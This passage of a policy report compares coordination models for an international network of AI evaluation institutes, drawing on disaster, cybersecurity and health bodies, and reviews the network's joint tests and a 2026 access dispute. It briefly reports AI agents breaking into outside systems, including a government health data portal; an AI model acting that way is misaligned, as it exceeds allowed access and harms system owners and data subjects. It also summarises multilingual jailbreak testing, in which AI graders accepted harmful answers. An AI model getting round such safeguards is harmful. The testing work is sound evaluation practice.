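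Survival is also a weak measure of success. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as zombies, which continue to exist but do little. About two in five of the surviving organisations were therefore zombies, and a study that counted only deaths would record them as successes. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and set policy with some independence.

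Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, examined performance more directly, using government evaluations and a survey of staff. He linked better performance to the independence officials have in practice, and argued that formal rules cannot guarantee this independence. He considered governments that use an organisation for narrow national ends a bigger obstacle to performance than officials who stray from their instructions. This is nearly the reverse of the concern in principal-agent theory, and it suggests that a permanent office could still achieve little if member governments control its every decision.

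### Which came first, the staff or the success

Reverse causation could affect all these findings on staff. Governments may give large secretariats to the organisations they value, and keep those organisations alive for the same reason. A large staff would then be a sign of government support and might contribute nothing to survival.

An invented set of 100 organisations shows how misleading this can be. Governments value half of them, and 90 per cent of those survive, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Within each group, size makes no difference to survival.

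| | Large secretariat | Small secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Valued by governments | 40, of which 36 survive | 10, of which 9 survive |
| Not much valued | 10, of which 5 survive | 40, of which 20 survive |
| Overall survival | 82% | 58% |

In this example, large secretariats appear to raise survival by 24 percentage points, even though staff make no difference. A researcher who could measure how much governments valued each organisation would recognise that this effect is false, but nobody has a good measure of that over two centuries.

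Timing also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Older organisations have had longer to hire people, and failing ones often lose staff before they close. Talented people also prefer to work at lively organisations, which could produce Gray's result even if they had no effect on how those organisations performed. Lall's result could arise if governments leave well-run organisations alone and interfere in badly run ones.

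A more convincing test would use staff increases unrelated to members' enthusiasm, such as one made possible by a host country's unexpected offer to pay for an office. APEC's reforms would not qualify. Its ministers raised the budget and strengthened the secretariat at around the same time, presumably because they wanted APEC to do more.

Research on chairs largely avoids this problem. The EU fixes the order of its presidencies years ahead, so a country that is already winning is no more likely to get the chair. The weak point of this research is that the chair can choose which laws to finish. The studies of chairs still give better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of staff, though the latter cover a wider range of organisations.

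### From lawmaking to a technical network

The two groups of studies agree that whoever coordinates affects outcomes, but they disagree about whether members should welcome that influence. Gray and Lall regard a secretariat's independence as a strength, whereas the bargaining studies treat a chair's freedom of action mainly as a chance to take more than its share. Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Counts of which organisations survive don't detect a bias that leaves one member 10 points worse off on a scale, and studies of who won don't measure whether a chair kept a failing group active.

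Häge's findings on the timetable probably carry over best to an AI network, because scarce meeting time constrains a group in much the same way whatever the subject. The bargaining results are harder to transfer. EU laws are binding and many pass by majority vote, while the Network's guidance is voluntary and members can refuse it. That should give the Network's chair less influence, although Warntjen found no significant difference in the chair's advantage between majority voting and unanimity. An EU chair also starts from a draft by the Commission. The Network has no equivalent body, so a coordinator that also leads the drafting may have more influence over the text than any EU presidency.

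The survival results are the least applicable to the Network. It has no secretariat of its own, so it is at or below the bottom of the range that Debre and Dijkstra studied, and adding the first five staff may have quite a different effect from growing from fifty to five hundred. Some informal groups have also lasted for decades without any office. For ten institutes that want to run tests together, becoming a zombie is a more realistic danger than formal dissolution. Gray (2026) has since proposed classifying organisations into four states of vitality based on what they observably do over time. Members could assess the Network in a similar way by counting completed tests and answered messages.

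Häge compared 40 presidencies, and an AI evaluation network whose chairs served one-year terms would need 40 years to produce enough data to repeat such a study. None of these researchers measured how quickly a coordinator reacts to an emergency. Van Gruisen's figures on the speed of decisions come closest, but even good results there are measured in months.

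## How emergency responders in other fields share or centralise the work

Emergency responders in other fields measure their delays in hours, and some publish the figures. Space agencies take turns answering requests for images of disasters. Computer security teams in Europe and Asia combine a rotating chair with a fixed secretariat, while permanent centres in Vienna and Geneva handle nuclear accidents and epidemics. All of them have to keep somebody on duty and persuade others to share bad news, as an AI incident desk would.

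### A duty that changes hands every week

Hurricane Mitch killed more than 11,000 people in Central America in October 1998. The French and European space agencies supplied satellite images of the floods and then proposed a standing service, the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters ("the Charter"), according to the Charter's *Genesis of the Charter*. The Charter now has 17 members, including the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Japanese space agencies and two American bodies. Members give free satellite images to authorities dealing with sudden disasters such as floods, earthquakes or oil spills.

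*Guidelines and information for entities applying for Charter Membership* (2016), from the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters, describes how the Charter handles a request for satellite images. A national disaster authority, or a United Nations office acting for one, contacts an operator on duty day and night. The operator checks the caller's identity and the request form, then passes the form to an emergency on-call officer, who decides which satellites would help most and sends orders to the agencies that own them. Each agency's order desk programs its satellites. Meanwhile, the Charter's secretariat finds a project manager, who has the images turned into maps and delivers them to the people who need them.

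Under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, the on-call officer's job rotates weekly among nine members: the space agencies of Argentina, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India and Russia, and the European Space Agency (ESA). The operator stays at ESRIN, an ESA site in Italy, as ESA's *International Charter on Space & Major Disasters* explains. Callers use a confidential telephone number that works all year, according to UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters*, so they don't need to know whose turn it is.

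Leadership rotates separately, with a different member becoming lead agency every six months to host the board meeting and oversee operations, administration and outside relations. The French agency took its seventh turn in October 2025 and appointed a larger team to handle the work, according to the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters' *CNES leads the International Charter*. Members can also share a turn. In a joint term in 2023 and 2024, the Canadian agency monitored calls while Europe's weather satellite organisation did the administration, as described in the Charter's *EUMETSAT and CSA lead the International Charter*. A small AI institute could take a turn as coordinator by sharing the work in a similar way.

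### How fast the Charter responds

The International Charter: Space and Major Disasters covered 85 disasters in 2024, a record and 22 more than the year before. The times below come from its *Annual Report 2024*.

| Stage | Who does it | Time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the request | On-call officer | 3 minutes at best, 4.1 hours at worst |
| Order the images | On-call officer | Normally within 2.5 hours, and within half a day in all but two cases |
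| Deliver the first map | Project manager and mapping specialists | Within a day in 10 cases, most often within four days |
| Report on the case | Project manager | Due within 45 days, often late |

The rota caused neither of the two long delays in ordering images. After an oil spill off Trinidad and Tobago, the requesting authority marked out a very large area and then could not be reached by telephone. In Colombia, a software fault stopped the system from creating one of the order forms.

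The maps take longer, partly because a satellite has to pass over the area and cloud may obscure it. The late reports are more worrying for anyone planning AI incident reviews. Project managers often wait for users to return a questionnaire, and the secretariat has then taken up to 32 days to approve a report. No one has a week set aside for assessing how well a case went, as officers do for ordering images.

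Workloads were uneven, with Argentina's officers taking 15 calls and ESA's taking four. The average was about nine calls per agency, and chance would produce roughly this much variation, so the difference isn't evidence that anyone avoided work.

The Charter's own figures show that officers from nine agencies can take turns and still have orders out within a few hours. They don't show whether a permanent staff would be faster, because no permanent centre does exactly the same job. The closest comparison is the EU's Copernicus emergency mapping service, which had 89 activations in 2024, but it also covers recovery, and the two services share images.

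### Why the rota survived a war

Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped the Arctic Council's meetings in 2022, but Russian officers were still taking their weeks on the Charter's rota in 2024. They handled 13 calls that year, more than the officers of any other agency except Argentina's, and the work included ordering images from Western satellites.

The rules of the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters leave a duty officer few political decisions. Under the *Text of the Charter* (2000), members agree in advance on how they will coordinate for each type of disaster. Once the secretariat has identified a crisis, it can arrange a response without a board vote. Members don't pay each other. The affected country or a UN body usually asks for help, so the officer doesn't have to accuse a government of hiding anything. Members also exclude disasters caused by armed conflict, which removes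 the cases most likely to divide them.

Training makes the officers reasonably interchangeable. They all practise in exercises twice a year because some of them rarely face a real call. An agency that wants to join the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters must first complete a site visit, a training session and a readiness test. Members don't have to join the on-call rota, but each must run an order desk and send someone to the board and the secretariat. The Charter's *Behind the Scenes* describes a secretariat made up of one representative from each member, which makes it closer to a consortium than to a permanent office.

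The technology is much less evenly shared. Although the service supposedly rotates, it relies on one member, ESA, for the parts that must work every day. ESA supplies the operator, and it developed and runs the software that handles every request. No fault in that software blocked requests for more than two hours in 2024, and its helpdesk dealt with about 1,300 questions in a year. ESA could leave with only 180 days' notice, although it would have to try to keep its current contribution going.

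The members' satellites are not interchangeable either. ESA's image-processing platform could read almost all files from some satellites but none from others, including one from the United Arab Emirates. It initially handled only 48 per cent of the files from a Russian satellite, mostly because of missing metadata and badly named folders. AI institutes that share test logs could have similar trouble unless they agree on a format.

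The Charter's scope is also deliberately narrow. It accepts requests only within about ten days of a disaster, doesn't cover droughts, and can turn a request down. In 2024 it covered about a tenth of recorded natural disasters of the relevant kinds. A rota suits work that starts clearly and ends quickly, but would be a poor way to monitor a slow harm such as chatbots' effect on mental health.

### The EU's computer security networks

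The EU has two networks for responding to serious cyberattacks. The CSIRTs Network connects national computer security incident response teams, whose technicians investigate attacks and help victims. EU-CyCLONe connects the officials who manage crises and passes the technicians' findings to political leaders. Both networks combine the rotating and permanent models, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is their permanent secretariat.

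The chair of EU-CyCLONe comes from the country that holds the Council presidency, according to ENISA's *EU CyCLONe*, so the chair changes every six months. Responsibility for the CSIRTs Network also follows the presidency, but three countries share it for 18 months, according to CERT-FR's *The EU CSIRTs Network*. The network's teams meet three times a year, exchange information daily and can step up cooperation without waiting for a meeting.

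ENISA runs the CSIRTs Network's communication tools, helps keep its contact lists current and organises exercises. It began preparing before the network formally met. Dufkova (2017), in *CSIRTs network*, reports that the mailing list had been in use since spring 2016 and that the first formal meeting was in February 2017. The first chair could therefore start with working channels, whereas a group that begins with only a rotating chair would have to build them during someone's term.

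The agency's staff are also fairly stable. About 6.4 per cent left in 2025, which its board considered too high, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The chair of EU-CyCLONe passed from Poland to Denmark in the middle of that year. ENISA spent or committed €26.7 million in 2025, but that sum also covers many other duties, so it overstates the cost of a secretariat for two networks.

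The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) sets out who does what in a large cyberattack. Each country remains responsible for its own response. The CSIRTs Network, with ENISA's support, combines the national teams' reports. EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences, proposes remedies and briefs ministers. Each network decides when to activate its emergency arrangements, so the technicians in the CSIRTs Network don't need to wait for EU-CyCLONe's crisis managers or the Council.

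The networks still lacked a common severity scale when the Council adopted the recommendation in June 2025. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on one. Until it does, one country might call an attack serious while another treats it as routine. AI institutes would find it harder to agree on a scale, since they have less experience of incidents and disagree about what counts as dangerous.

The largest published test was Cyber Europe 2024, a two-day exercise about attacks on energy supplies. About 5,000 people took part, and more than 90 per cent of the players said they felt better prepared. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* also reports that countries needed better cross-border coordination within the affected industries, and enough resources to support it. Participants reported incidents to national authorities efficiently but had trouble showing how an incident in one country might affect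 others.

Those problems have little to do with a rotating chair. However, the June exercise was a poor test of how a new chair would cope with a surprise, because Belgium had held the presidency for more than five months and everyone knew the date in advance. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a stronger operational role for ENISA, the permanent body, including active participation in both networks, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026).

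### APCERT: one host, elected leaders

The Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT) does similar work without the backing of an institution like the EU. Computer security teams from the region founded it in 2003. Under its operating rules, the full members elect a steering committee, and one committee member chairs the group. Japan's national coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, has provided the secretariat since the start.

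This hosted secretariat has lasted more than twenty years in a region with many political disputes. Teams from China and Taiwan belong to APCERT, although their governments have no official relations. Members probably accept a permanent Japanese secretariat because its work is mainly administrative and the teams handle incidents themselves. They also elect the chair, so they can choose a team with enough staff, which a strict rotation would not allow.

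APCERT holds an annual drill in which teams analyse an invented attack and contact one another about it. This checks whether contact details still work and whether teams can understand each other's reports. The public summaries usually describe the scenario and list who took part, but include little about how quickly each team answered. The summaries are good evidence that members keep practising together, but weak evidence of how well the teams would do in a real emergency.

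### The nuclear centre that had to wait for facts

After the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to report at once any accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. It also requires each member country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to have a contact point available at all times. The IAEA's contact point is now its Incident and Emergency Centre, founded in 2005.

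After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011, the centre operated around the clock for 54 days. It relayed information between Japan and other governments and coordinated offers of help. A small country holding a rotating chair would have found it very hard to supply enough people for that long.

But the centre relied on information from Japanese authorities, who were themselves struggling to find out what was happening. Governments and journalists complained that the agency's updates were late and lacked detail. Its director-general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information. Meanwhile, countries made their own judgements. Japan had ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away.

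The IAEA offered no forecast that might have helped governments choose between these distances, because its emergency role did not include forecasting how an accident would develop. Its members added forecasting to that role in an action plan in September 2011, but the centre still depends largely on the country where an accident happens for its facts.

Any coordinator would have needed data from inside the plant, so rotation would not have helped here. The nearest equivalent for AI is a developer's logs. An international duty desk without a right to see them could spend the first days of an incident repeating the company's statements.

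### WHO and the cost of caution

The World Health Organization (WHO) had more authority during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 but was slow to use it. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. Its director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

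Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it unprecedented at the end of that month and warned in June that it was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that officials discussed declaring one in June but worried that this would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

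WHO was also short of money. Its budget for outbreaks and crises had fallen from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the organisation lacked the capacity and culture to run a full emergency response. Officials' timidity therefore does not fully explain the delay, although a declaration costs little and WHO could have made one sooner.

WHO then created a contingency fund that can release money within a day, and in 2016 it brought its emergency work into one programme with a single chain of command. When Ebola broke out in the west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2018, WHO released money within hours. Vaccination with a new vaccine began within two weeks and helped end the outbreak that July, after 33 deaths.

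A much larger outbreak began in the east of the country a week later. WHO already had people and money ready, but it took almost a year to declare an international emergency. Its expert committee had advised against doing so three times. The reforms seem to have made WHO quicker to send help without making it much quicker to declare emergencies.

WHO's finances have since weakened. The United States, long the largest contributor, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. Members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed, and the organisation planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff. Members also agreed to raise their regular contributions by 20 per cent, which makes WHO less dependent on any one donor but does not replace the lost money.

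### A catalogue one day from losing its funding

Computer security teams had a similar scare over a much smaller sum of money. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number, so a software company in California and a hospital in France can confirm they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government.

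On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that this funding would expire the next day. The government extended the contract for 11 months just before the deadline, so the service did not stop. The episode shows how vulnerable the catalogue was to losing its funding, but not how much damage a closure would have done.

Most of the daily work was already shared. More than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, could assign numbers to flaws within their own area. But they all relied on one central database and one set of rules, and a single government paid for both, so sharing the daily work had not protected the small part everyone needed.

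Some members of the catalogue's board responded by setting up a foundation to seek wider funding. Europe also took on more of the work when ENISA launched a European vulnerability database in 2025 and became the CVE programme's central contact for European authorities. An EU directive had already required the database, so it was not simply a response to the scare. It gives European teams another place to look, but the two catalogues could diverge if they stopped sharing the same numbers.

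### What rotating duty would need in AI

The Charter's permanent contact point would be the easiest part to copy. One institute could host a telephone number and a secure mailbox while duty officers elsewhere took turns handling the reports. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time staff after allowing for holidays. The Network's members are spread across Asia, Australia, Europe, Africa and North America, so they could instead divide each day between them and avoid most night shifts. That would require up to three handovers a day and a shared log clear enough for the next officer to continue the work.

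Standard procedures would be harder to write for AI incidents. A disaster authority that contacts the Charter already knows it has a flood, but responders to a suspected AI incident often have to establish first whether AI caused it. Members could still agree on instructions for recognisable cases, such as stolen model weights or an agent that has entered outside systems, as some agents did in [the incidents of 2026](#). They would also need a common severity scale, or the response to a report might depend on which country was on duty that week.

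Practice matters more when real calls are rare. If ten institutes shared the duty equally and ten calls in total came at random over a year, each institute would have about a 35 per cent chance of receiving none. The Charter's officers hold two exercises a year even though their agencies averaged more than nine real calls each in 2024. An AI rota would probably need more frequent drills, including some without notice.

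Having interchangeable members is the condition that AI institutes are least able to meet, because few of them have the resources and access to examine a frontier model. If the duty officer had to investigate each incident personally, the quality of the response would depend heavily on which institute was on duty that week.

The Charter handles a similar problem by separating dispatch from analysis. Its on-call officers order images from satellites that other agencies own, and specialists make the maps. The expertise is still quite concentrated, since one UN satellite centre supplied 25 of the 85 project managers in 2024. A duty officer in Kenya or Singapore could likewise send a suspicious case to the British or American institute to examine. Those institutes would have to commit in advance to answering quickly, much as Charter members give disaster requests priority over everything except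 the safety of their satellites.

This would work only if developers cooperated. When one satellite is unavailable, another can often photograph the same flood, but only the developer and its hosting partners may hold the records of a closed model. Models with downloadable weights are easier to investigate because any institute with enough computing power can examine its own copy, though the institute still would not have the logs of whoever misused the model.

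A permanent AI office would face the same pressure as WHO if it needed the goodwill of the country where a developer is based. Members could reduce that pressure by separating factual alerts from formal judgements. Staff might, for example, have to tell all members about a credible report within 24 hours, even if the developer's government had not replied, and leave any statement about blame or severity to the chair. Weekly rotation also offers some protection, because an officer whose government wanted to suppress a report would soon have to hand the file to someone else. Adding a second officer from another country would be safer still, because a week is a long time in an emergency.

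Legal protection would also make officers less hesitant to issue warnings. Authorities that request images through the Charter must confirm that nobody will sue the Charter's members if something goes wrong. A mistaken warning about an AI model could cost its developer a great deal of money, and an officer who might face a lawsuit would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

Even if members shared the work, a budget cut in one country could close the whole service if that country's institute hosted the contact point, the software and the incident records at its own expense. A second institute could keep a working copy of the system and take over for a day every few months to prove that it can. The records would need more care than the CVE catalogue, which anyone can download, because some would describe how to repeat an attack. Members would have to agree beforehand who may hold the second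 copy, and that could be as contentious as choosing a host.

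## The record of shared AI evaluation, 2024 to 2026

The Network has operated for two years without a permanent office. Its members have run three joint tests, completed one guide for testers and changed their leader once, after a long vacancy. This short record is the most direct evidence of how AI institutes share work.

### Who has led the Network

The United States was the first chair, represented by Elizabeth Kelly, director of the American institute. She resigned after President Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The United States remained the chair country but left the post empty.

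The fullest account of what followed is a July 2025 article in THE AI, *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, which quotes the head of the South Korean institute. It reports that the directors discussed the vacancy at the Paris AI summit, where Oliver Ilott, then head of the British institute, expressed interest. Members elected him that July at a meeting in Vancouver, for a term due to start in November. The details deserve some caution because there seems to be no other public report of the vote, and the article dates the Paris summit to May instead of February.

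When the UK government announced the change in December 2025, it said that Britain would be "Network Coordinator" and did not mention a chair, an election or Ilott. By then Adam Beaumont was the British institute's interim director, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete was its director. The institute therefore had three heads in the fourteen months after the reported vote, so any continuity it offered the other members must have come from more junior staff.

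It is unclear how long Britain will remain coordinator. UK AISI described itself as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term. But as of early December 2026, members do not appear to have published a fixed term or named a coordinator for 2027. Britain may continue in the role. If another institute takes over in January without private notice, it will have about as little time to prepare as Malta had at the OSCE.

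Members also spent part of 2025 arguing about the Network's name. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name that February, as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reported, and the American institute had switched to "Standards". In July both wanted the Network to drop "Safety" too, while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep it. In December members adopted a name that contains none of the three words. They reached this compromise without a permanent official to broker it, but it took at least five months.

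### Who did the work and who paid

No public document shows who paid for the Network's administration. Members pledged $11 million at the 2024 launch, but the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the money was for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud. Each institute presumably paid its own staff.

The joint tests give a better idea of who did the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did in each of the three exercises.

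| Institute | Exercises it helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Singapore has never chaired the Network, but it did much of a secretariat's work on the tests. In the second exercise, it ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the instructions for human graders, built the scoring tool, and led the analysis. In practice, two members did most of the Network's work.

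National wealth does not fully explain who ran models, since Canada is rich and ran none. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the first report names only its three leaders.

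Members also shared other duties, and the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. Each member publishes the Network's documents on its own website, and the versions do not always agree. For example, the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan among the leaders of the third exercise, while the exercise's own report names only Singapore and Britain. This mistake is harmless, but a single archive would prevent mistakes of this kind.

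### What the three joint tests found

| Date | Leaders | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking tasks |
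| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Two unnamed models in each strand | AI agents: 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two sets of hacking tasks |

In the first exercise, experts from the three leading institutes met every week and gave the same model the same questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, in mathematics, Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the difference to the settings for how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and how long the model could reason before it was cut off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

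The gap in reading comprehension was larger, and deliberately so. The American team spent extra time refining its prompts and scored 82.7, while Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. Any of the three governments could have published its own score in good faith if it had tested alone. The institutes acknowledged that the questions were too easy to reveal much about a modern model, because the purpose of the exercise was to practise working together.

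The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, some harmless and some asking for help with crime, privacy violations or plagiarism. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking, where a user tries to trick the model into ignoring its rules. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

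An AI grader also marked every answer. It disagreed with the humans in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9 per cent in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but still gave the harmful advice. A group of institutes that relied on automated grading to save time would have missed these harmful answers.

Translation caused subtler problems. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. Somebody has to catch such cases before testing starts, and a coordinator in one country is unlikely to know the law in nine others.

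For the cybersecurity strand, Britain ran 800 attempts at hacking tasks and collected about 130,000 answers to a set of questions France supplied. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand. It reports that members saved time by agreeing on prompts and software before they began, which they had not done in the first exercise.

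The third exercise was the largest. Singapore's strand gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking, and checked whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other. An agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools.

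The Farsi results show that a pass rate can mislead. One model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team concluded that this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team therefore expects the model to become less safe as its Farsi improves. AI graders also had more trouble judging agents than chat. They disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and language, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

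In the cybersecurity strand, agents solved almost no extra tasks when the amount of text they could process was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words). Faults in the test environment probably lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist.

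The report's analysis shows that one model did worse as its answers became more random while the other was barely affected, but its list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models. A permanent editor might have caught the error, though permanent offices also make mistakes.

### How the lessons carried over

Members learned from one exercise to the next. After the second, they decided to use two AI graders instead of one and to hide the AI's marks from the human graders, who might otherwise have copied them. Much of this continuity seems to have come from people staying involved. Judging by the lists of contributors, nine of the twelve Singaporeans and all four Kenyans who worked on the second exercise's language report also worked on the third exercise.

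The Network could therefore keep some of its knowledge without a secretariat, but much of that knowledge depended on one team in Singapore. If that team moved to other work, the other members would have the published reports and whatever logs Singapore had kept.

The exercises were also fairly undemanding politically. They were meant to improve methods, and the first two used models whose weights anyone can download. There is no sign that any of the three involved a model before its release. Britain and the United States did more sensitive work outside the Network. In September 2025 NIST announced that the two countries' institutes had jointly looked for security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies had made improvements as a result.

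### From shared tests to shared guidance

In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Some of the points match problems from the joint tests. For example, members agreed that testers should read transcripts to check for faults, report how uncertain their results are, and choose in advance whether to measure a model at its best or as people would normally use it. That choice would have explained the gap in reading scores in 2024. The open questions included how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone, and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

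Britain and the United States presented this eight-point agreement differently. UK AISI wrote about trust and shared understanding. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) stressed that the consensus reflected the American institute's efforts, including its draft guidelines, and that the institute took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network has no common office to publish a version on behalf of all ten members.

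The best-practice guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. They wrote it to complement the American institute's guidelines, so the American work still shaped the text after Britain took over as coordinator. According to UK AISI, three members also each addressed an open question. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems and Canada about what to disclose. France advised institutes with little money to start with quick tests and to ask what decision a result could change. Dividing the questions this way required little of the coordinator and gave three other institutes credit for the work. Members planned to write about AI agents next.

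### Whether output slowed when the leadership changed

| Date | Published work | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First joint test | United States |
| February 2025 | Second joint test | Around the time Kelly left |
| July 2025 | Third joint test | Post vacant |
| February 2026 | Eight points of agreement | United Kingdom |
| July 2026 | Best-practice guidance | United Kingdom |

The intervals between these publications were three, five, seven and five months. The seven-month interval included the end of the vacancy, the argument over the name and the British takeover. The change of leadership may therefore have caused some delay, but five dates are too few to show that it did.

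Members completed their largest joint testing exercise while nobody held the chair, and the United States, which was still formally the chair country, did not take part. Britain and Singapore could continue the tests because they used their own staff and did not need the chair's permission for each step.

No joint test has followed since Britain became coordinator. Adan and colleagues looked for exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. Members had decided to turn their experience into guidance, and the British institute had a lot of its own testing to do in 2026, so the gap does not show that the Network tests more without a leader. Still, a coordinator with urgent national work may have less time for other members' work, and members have published nothing that would show whether this happened.

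The chair may matter more for decisions that involve the whole group. Members agreed on their mission in November 2024, when Kelly was chair, and on their name and principles after they had chosen Britain as chair. While the chair was vacant, they produced technical results but no comparable statement. This timing may be unrelated to the vacancy, since it makes sense to run some tests before writing principles about testing.

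### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Britain's value as a coordinator depends partly on its experience with the most advanced models, and American companies make most of them. During 2026 the American government took more control over who could see these models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order under which developers would voluntarily show certain models to the US government before any other "trusted partner". The threshold for including a model is classified. The order appeared in June, and in August the White House introduced a framework for classified cybersecurity reviews, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

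In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the British institute. De Zoete confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic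 to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

The American reason was plausible, because a model that can find security flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and AI agents had broken into outside systems several times that year. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. But a delay for one country's benefit leaves its partners exposed for longer, since their systems may have the same flaws.

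The companies had to choose between a government that regulates them and a testing body they had agreed to work with. Anthropic said in its release announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. It is unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything.

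The timing was awkward for Britain because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that same week, presenting his country as an "honest broker" that could help write one set of global standards for advanced AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he also planned to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. President Trump dismissed global AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

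The White House reversed its decision within about two and a half weeks. CNA cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without a conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that his institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and that he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III.

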